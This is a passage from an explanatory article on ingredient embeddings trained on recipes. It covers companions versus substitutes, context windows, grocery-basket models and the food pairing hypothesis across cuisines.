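The May paper states that the code and vectors were not available, but Kaikaku has since released all three models. Kaikaku's *epicure-cooc* provides the recipe-only vectors for all 1,790 ingredients, and Hugging Face, which hosts the models, lists a licence that allows reuse. The vectors from the April study, which used a merged list, were proprietary when that paper appeared.

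The examples on the release pages only partly match the paper. The nearest neighbours of chicken are the same, with the same cosines. But when rice is rotated 30 degrees towards South Asian cuisine in the blended model, the paper gives chana dal, fenugreek leaf and urad dal, while Kaikaku's *epicure-core* lists turmeric, mustard seed and fenugreek seed. Both lists are sensible, but the released direction for South Asian food seems to differ from the published one.

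No independent team seems to have replicated either study yet. *Ask AI what goes with chicken*, The Decoder's news report on the release, notes that the paper's examples are hand-picked and that results are probably less stable for regions with few recipes. The corpus has about 1.5 million East Asian recipes but only 47,462 South Asian and 40,618 Latin American ones.

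## Why is a recipe not like a sentence?

The training arithmetic is the same for ingredient lists and sentences, but ingredients in a list relate to one another differently from words in a sentence.

### No ingredient describes another

Sentences about queens contain "she" and "her", and sentences about lemons contain "sour" and "sharp". Words that signal a property, such as being female or sour, occur near the names of everything that has it, so "she" turns up near queen, aunt and waitress. The step from king to queen therefore changes the surrounding words in much the same way as the step from uncle to aunt. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) calls this change a context-shift.

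An ingredient list may contain lemon, butter and fish, but it doesn't describe lemon as sour. Even the "sour" in "sour cream" is lost, because skip-gram treats each ingredient's name as an ID number. Lemon's sourness can affect its vector only by changing which other ingredients go into the dish. If cooks tend to add something sour to fatty food, then lemon, lime and vinegar will all appear with fatty ingredients, and their vectors can encode that.

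Cooks also choose ingredients for reasons other than flavour. In *Flavor network and the principles of food pairing*, Ahn, Ahnert and colleagues (2011) note that eggs hold a dish together and paprika colours it, and that flavour depends as much on the cooking as on the ingredients. A full recipe includes instructions in ordinary prose, but the food embeddings described so far use only the ingredients.

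### Companions and substitutes

Companions are items that appear together, such as chicken and garlic. Substitutes are items that appear alongside the same other items, such as beef and pork, whether or not they ever appear together. Linguists call companions syntagmatic and substitutes paradigmatic. *The Corpus Replication Task* (2018) gives "hermetically sealed" as an example of companions, and "apple" and "pear" as an example of substitutes.

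Here are five made-up recipes.

1. Chicken, garlic, rice
2. Pork, garlic, rice
3. Chicken, garlic, onion
4. Pork, garlic, onion
5. Butter, sugar, flour

The table counts how many recipes each pair of savoury ingredients shares. The last column compares each row with chicken's.

| | chicken | pork | garlic | rice | onion | Cosine with chicken's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
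| pork | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| garlic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 |
| rice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| onion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Garlic is chicken's closest companion in these counts. The five recipes yield 30 word–context pairs, and by chance we would expect 4 × 8 / 30 = 1.07 of them to have chicken as the word and garlic as the context. There are 2, so the PMI is log 1.875, or 0.63. Chicken and pork never share a recipe, but their rows are identical, so they are perfect substitutes.

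Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector. Comparing a word vector with other word vectors finds the word's substitutes, and comparing it with context vectors finds its companions. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016) showed this in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, using word2vec vectors trained on 618 million search queries. The word vectors nearest to the one for "yale" were those for "harvard", "nyu" and "cornell", while the nearest context vectors were those for "faculty", "alumni" and "orientation".

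Ingredient lists blur the distinction between ingredients that are used together and ingredients that can replace each other, because ingredients used together also share contexts. Garlic's row has a cosine of 0.41 with chicken's only because both occur with rice and onion. In a recipe of eight ingredients, about the average in Ahn and colleagues' data, any two ingredients have the other six in common. In text, the window moves with the word, so two words in a sentence share only some of their contexts.

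### Window size and word order

With text, a researcher can shift the balance between similarity and relatedness by changing the context window. *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness* (Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones, 2018) compared skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia with two sets of human judgements. For the first set, raters scored similarity and were told to ignore relatedness, so coast and shore scored 9.00 while clothes and closet scored 1.96. For the second, people named things related to a cue word. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

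| Human judgement | Word–word cosine, window 3 | Word–word cosine, window 10 | Word–context cosine, window 3 | Word–context cosine, window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Relatedness | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Word–word cosines match similarity better, and word–context cosines match relatedness better. Widening the window improves the match with relatedness. The differences are small but in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

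Using grammatical relations as contexts is another way to favour substitutes. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) used a word's grammatical partners as its contexts instead of the words near it, and got vectors that reflect a word's function more and its topic less. *A Deeper Look into Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the example of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. Its vector is near that of Dumbledore, a character in the same books, when the contexts are nearby words, but near that of Sunnydale, the fictional town in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, when the contexts are grammatical.

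An ingredient list has no grammar, so a short window only loses information. If the program counts only adjacent ingredients in the five recipes, chicken, pork, rice and onion each occur twice with garlic and with nothing else. Their rows are identical, so rice looks as good a substitute for chicken as pork does. Listing the garlic last would change the result but not the dishes. The whole recipe is therefore the safer context, but a wide context also favours ingredients that are used together over ones that can replace each other.

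### What is near chicken?

The three Epicure models show how much the choice of contexts matters. The table lists chicken's five nearest neighbours in each, as Radzikowski and Chen report them.

| Model | Nearest neighbours of chicken |
|---|---|
| Recipe-only | garlic, onion, black pepper, turkey, carrot |
| Blended | pork, beef, chicken broth, peanut, cream of chicken soup |
| Chemistry-guided | beef, pork, cream of chicken soup, buffalo wing sauce, peanut |

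The recipe-only model mostly returns companions, while the other two rank substitutes first. The difference comes from walks through flavour molecules, which link ingredients that contain the same molecules, as different meats do. The division has exceptions, since turkey is a substitute and buffalo wing sauce is a companion.

The recipe-only model returns companions even though comparing vectors of the same kind should favour substitutes. This is partly because companions share so many contexts. The random walks further blur the difference between companions and substitutes, because they also make ingredients that never share a recipe contexts for each other.

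This affects any axis drawn through such vectors. Flour and egg yolk occur with sugar, so an axis from unsweet to sweet ingredients is likely to put them towards the sweet end. The axis would then measure whether an ingredient goes into sweet dishes, which only partly matches whether it tastes sweet.

### Shopping baskets

Economists face the same problem with supermarket receipts. They call two products complements if lowering the price of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if raising the price of one does. Customers often buy nappies and baby formula together, but the two are not complements, because a shop that runs out of formula sells just as many nappies.

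Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017), in *SHOPPER*, modelled 570,878 baskets from a large grocery store. Their model, like skip-gram, gives each item two vectors: its attributes α, and its interactions ρ with the attributes of other items. Each customer also has a vector of preferences θ. In the simplest version, the probability that the customer next picks item c is proportional to

exp(θ·α_c + ρ_c·m),

where m is the average attribute vector of the items already in the basket. The receipts don't record the order in which customers picked things up, so the program averages over random orders. The full model adds prices and seasons.

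The fitted model gives two scores for a pair of items c and d. Complementarity is the average of ρ_c·α_d and ρ_d·α_c. Exchangeability compares what customers would probably add to a basket that holds only c with what they would probably add to one that holds only d, and 0 means no difference. In the five recipes, half of chicken's co-occurrences are with garlic, a quarter with rice and a quarter with onion. The same is true of pork, so the exchangeability score for chicken and pork would be 0.

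| Item | Strongest complement | Most exchangeable item |
|---|---|---|
| Soft taco tortillas | Taco seasoning (2.40) | Fajita-size tortillas (0.05) |
| Hot dog buns | Frankfurters (2.99) | Another brand of hot dog buns (0.11) |
| Mustard | Hot dog buns (0.50) | Another brand of mustard (0.15) |

Exchangeability alone doesn't identify substitutes, because hot dogs and buns both go with ketchup and so look exchangeable. Ruiz and colleagues found that pairs tend to be substitutes if they are exchangeable and not complementary. The complements are imperfect too, since mustard's second-strongest complement was a pack of forks, presumably because people buy both for barbecues.

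Prices changed often over the 97 weeks of data, which gave the model something close to an experiment. If two products are linked only because the same kind of people buy them, a price rise for one shouldn't reduce sales of the other. Recipes have no prices, so they don't allow this test. Soy sauce and sesame oil may share recipes because each improves the other or because both belong to East Asian cooking, and the counts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

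Customers' preferences also predicted purchases better than the other items in their baskets did. On two months of held-out purchases, grouped into 374 categories, a model that used only customers' preferences gave the items people bought a probability 23 per cent higher, on average, than the best model that used only the rest of the basket. A version of SHOPPER that used both gave them a probability 45 per cent higher than the basket-only model did. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of what looks like interaction between items comes from who is choosing them. In recipes, the nearest equivalent to the customer is the cuisine.

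### A pairing rule that reverses

The food pairing hypothesis holds that ingredients taste good together if they share flavour compounds. Ahn and colleagues tested whether cooks follow it. They used 56,498 recipes from two American websites and a Korean one, covering 381 ingredients and 1,021 compounds. They scored each recipe by the average number of compounds shared by each pair of its ingredients. A recipe for pork chops with apple and cheddar scored 60, and a sauce of chicken broth, mustard and cream scored 0. They compared each cuisine with random recipes that used every ingredient as often as the real ones did.

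A 2011 study found that North American and Western European recipes paired ingredients that share flavor compounds more often than chance predicts, while East Asian and Southern European recipes did so less often. According to Northeastern University's *Adding the flavor to food science*, the average pair shared 11.7 compounds in North American cooking and 6.2 in East Asian cooking. *Analysis of Food Pairing in Regional Cuisines of India* reports a strong negative pattern for Indian cooking, meaning that paired ingredients share fewer compounds than chance predicts. *Foodpairing and Embeddings* treats the Indian result as a rebuttal of the 2011 study, but that study had already found a negative pattern in two regions.

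A few ingredients produce most of the effect. Removing the 13 that contribute most made the North American pattern statistically insignificant, and removing the top five did the same for East Asia. The North American ingredients include milk, butter, cocoa, vanilla, cream and egg, and at least one of the 13 appears in 74.4 per cent of that region's recipes. The North American pattern may therefore reflect baking with dairy products more than a general preference for shared flavours.

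A rule that reverses between cuisines largely cancels out when a program trains on all of them together. Suppose half of all ingredients contain some compound, and two ingredients that match on it (both have it or both lack it) appear together 1.2 times as often as chance predicts in one cuisine and 0.8 times as often in another. If the ingredients are equally common in both cuisines and each cuisine supplies half the recipes, the average is 1.0, so the combined table contains no pattern for the compound and the vectors have no axis for it. If four fifths of the recipes come from the first cuisine, the average is 1.12, which leaves 60 per cent of that cuisine's effect.

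Vectors trained only on the second cuisine could still have an axis for the compound. An ingredient's word and context vectors would have opposite signs along that axis, much as sodium's word vector matches the context vector of an element unlike sodium.

Cuisine itself doesn't cancel. Suppose two cuisines supply equal numbers of recipes, and cooks within each one combine ingredients at random. Some ingredients are nine times as common in the first cuisine as in the second, and others the reverse. In the combined table, two ingredients typical of the same cuisine co-occur 1.64 times as often as chance predicts, and two typical of different cuisines co-occur 0.36 times as often. That is an attribute with a strength of 0.64, slightly more than royalty had in the four-word example, even though the cooks choose their combinations at random. This helps to explain why cuisine is so prominent in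 food embeddings. *Foodpairing and Embeddings* grouped ingredients by their vectors, and the Asian ones split off first, before meats, starches and cheeses.

### What more recipes would change

Recipe collections are much smaller than text collections, but they also have far fewer possible pairs, so recipe data isn't sparse when measured by average co-occurrences per pair. At eight ingredients each, Epicure's 4.14 million recipes contain about 33 million ingredient mentions, while Google's news text had six billion words. The recipes give an average of about 72 co-occurrences per cell in a 1,790 × 1,790 table. The Wikipedia table that Karkada and colleagues used, with 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000, would have about 44 per cell with a window of five words on either side.

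The average hides large differences between ingredients and between cuisines. In Ahn and colleagues' data, egg appears in 20,951 recipes, while jasmine tea and 15 other ingredients appear in one each. The data include 2,512 East Asian recipes and 41,525 North American ones. A larger and better balanced collection would produce more reliable vectors for rare ingredients and for cuisines with few recipes.

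More recipes wouldn't add many basic ingredients, though. Every ingredient has patterns of use unrelated to the property of interest, and their effects average out only over many ingredients, as the seasonal words did for the months. With 1,790 contexts instead of 25,000, there is less averaging, and collecting more recipes would let us measure these effects more precisely but wouldn't make them smaller.

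More recipes also would not show the combinations that cooks never try. Ahn and colleagues calculate that there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose eight ingredients from 300, while the largest recipe sites hold about a million recipes. A missing pair may taste bad, or its ingredients may come from regions that rarely traded with each other.

Recipes that recorded what cooks used when an ingredient ran out would help more, because they would distinguish substitutes from ingredients that go together, much as price changes do in shops. Training on cooking instructions and reviews would also help, because they contain descriptive words such as "sour" that ingredient lists lack. But the vectors would then be ordinary word embeddings, so a sourness axis in them would no longer be evidence that combinations of ingredients encode taste.
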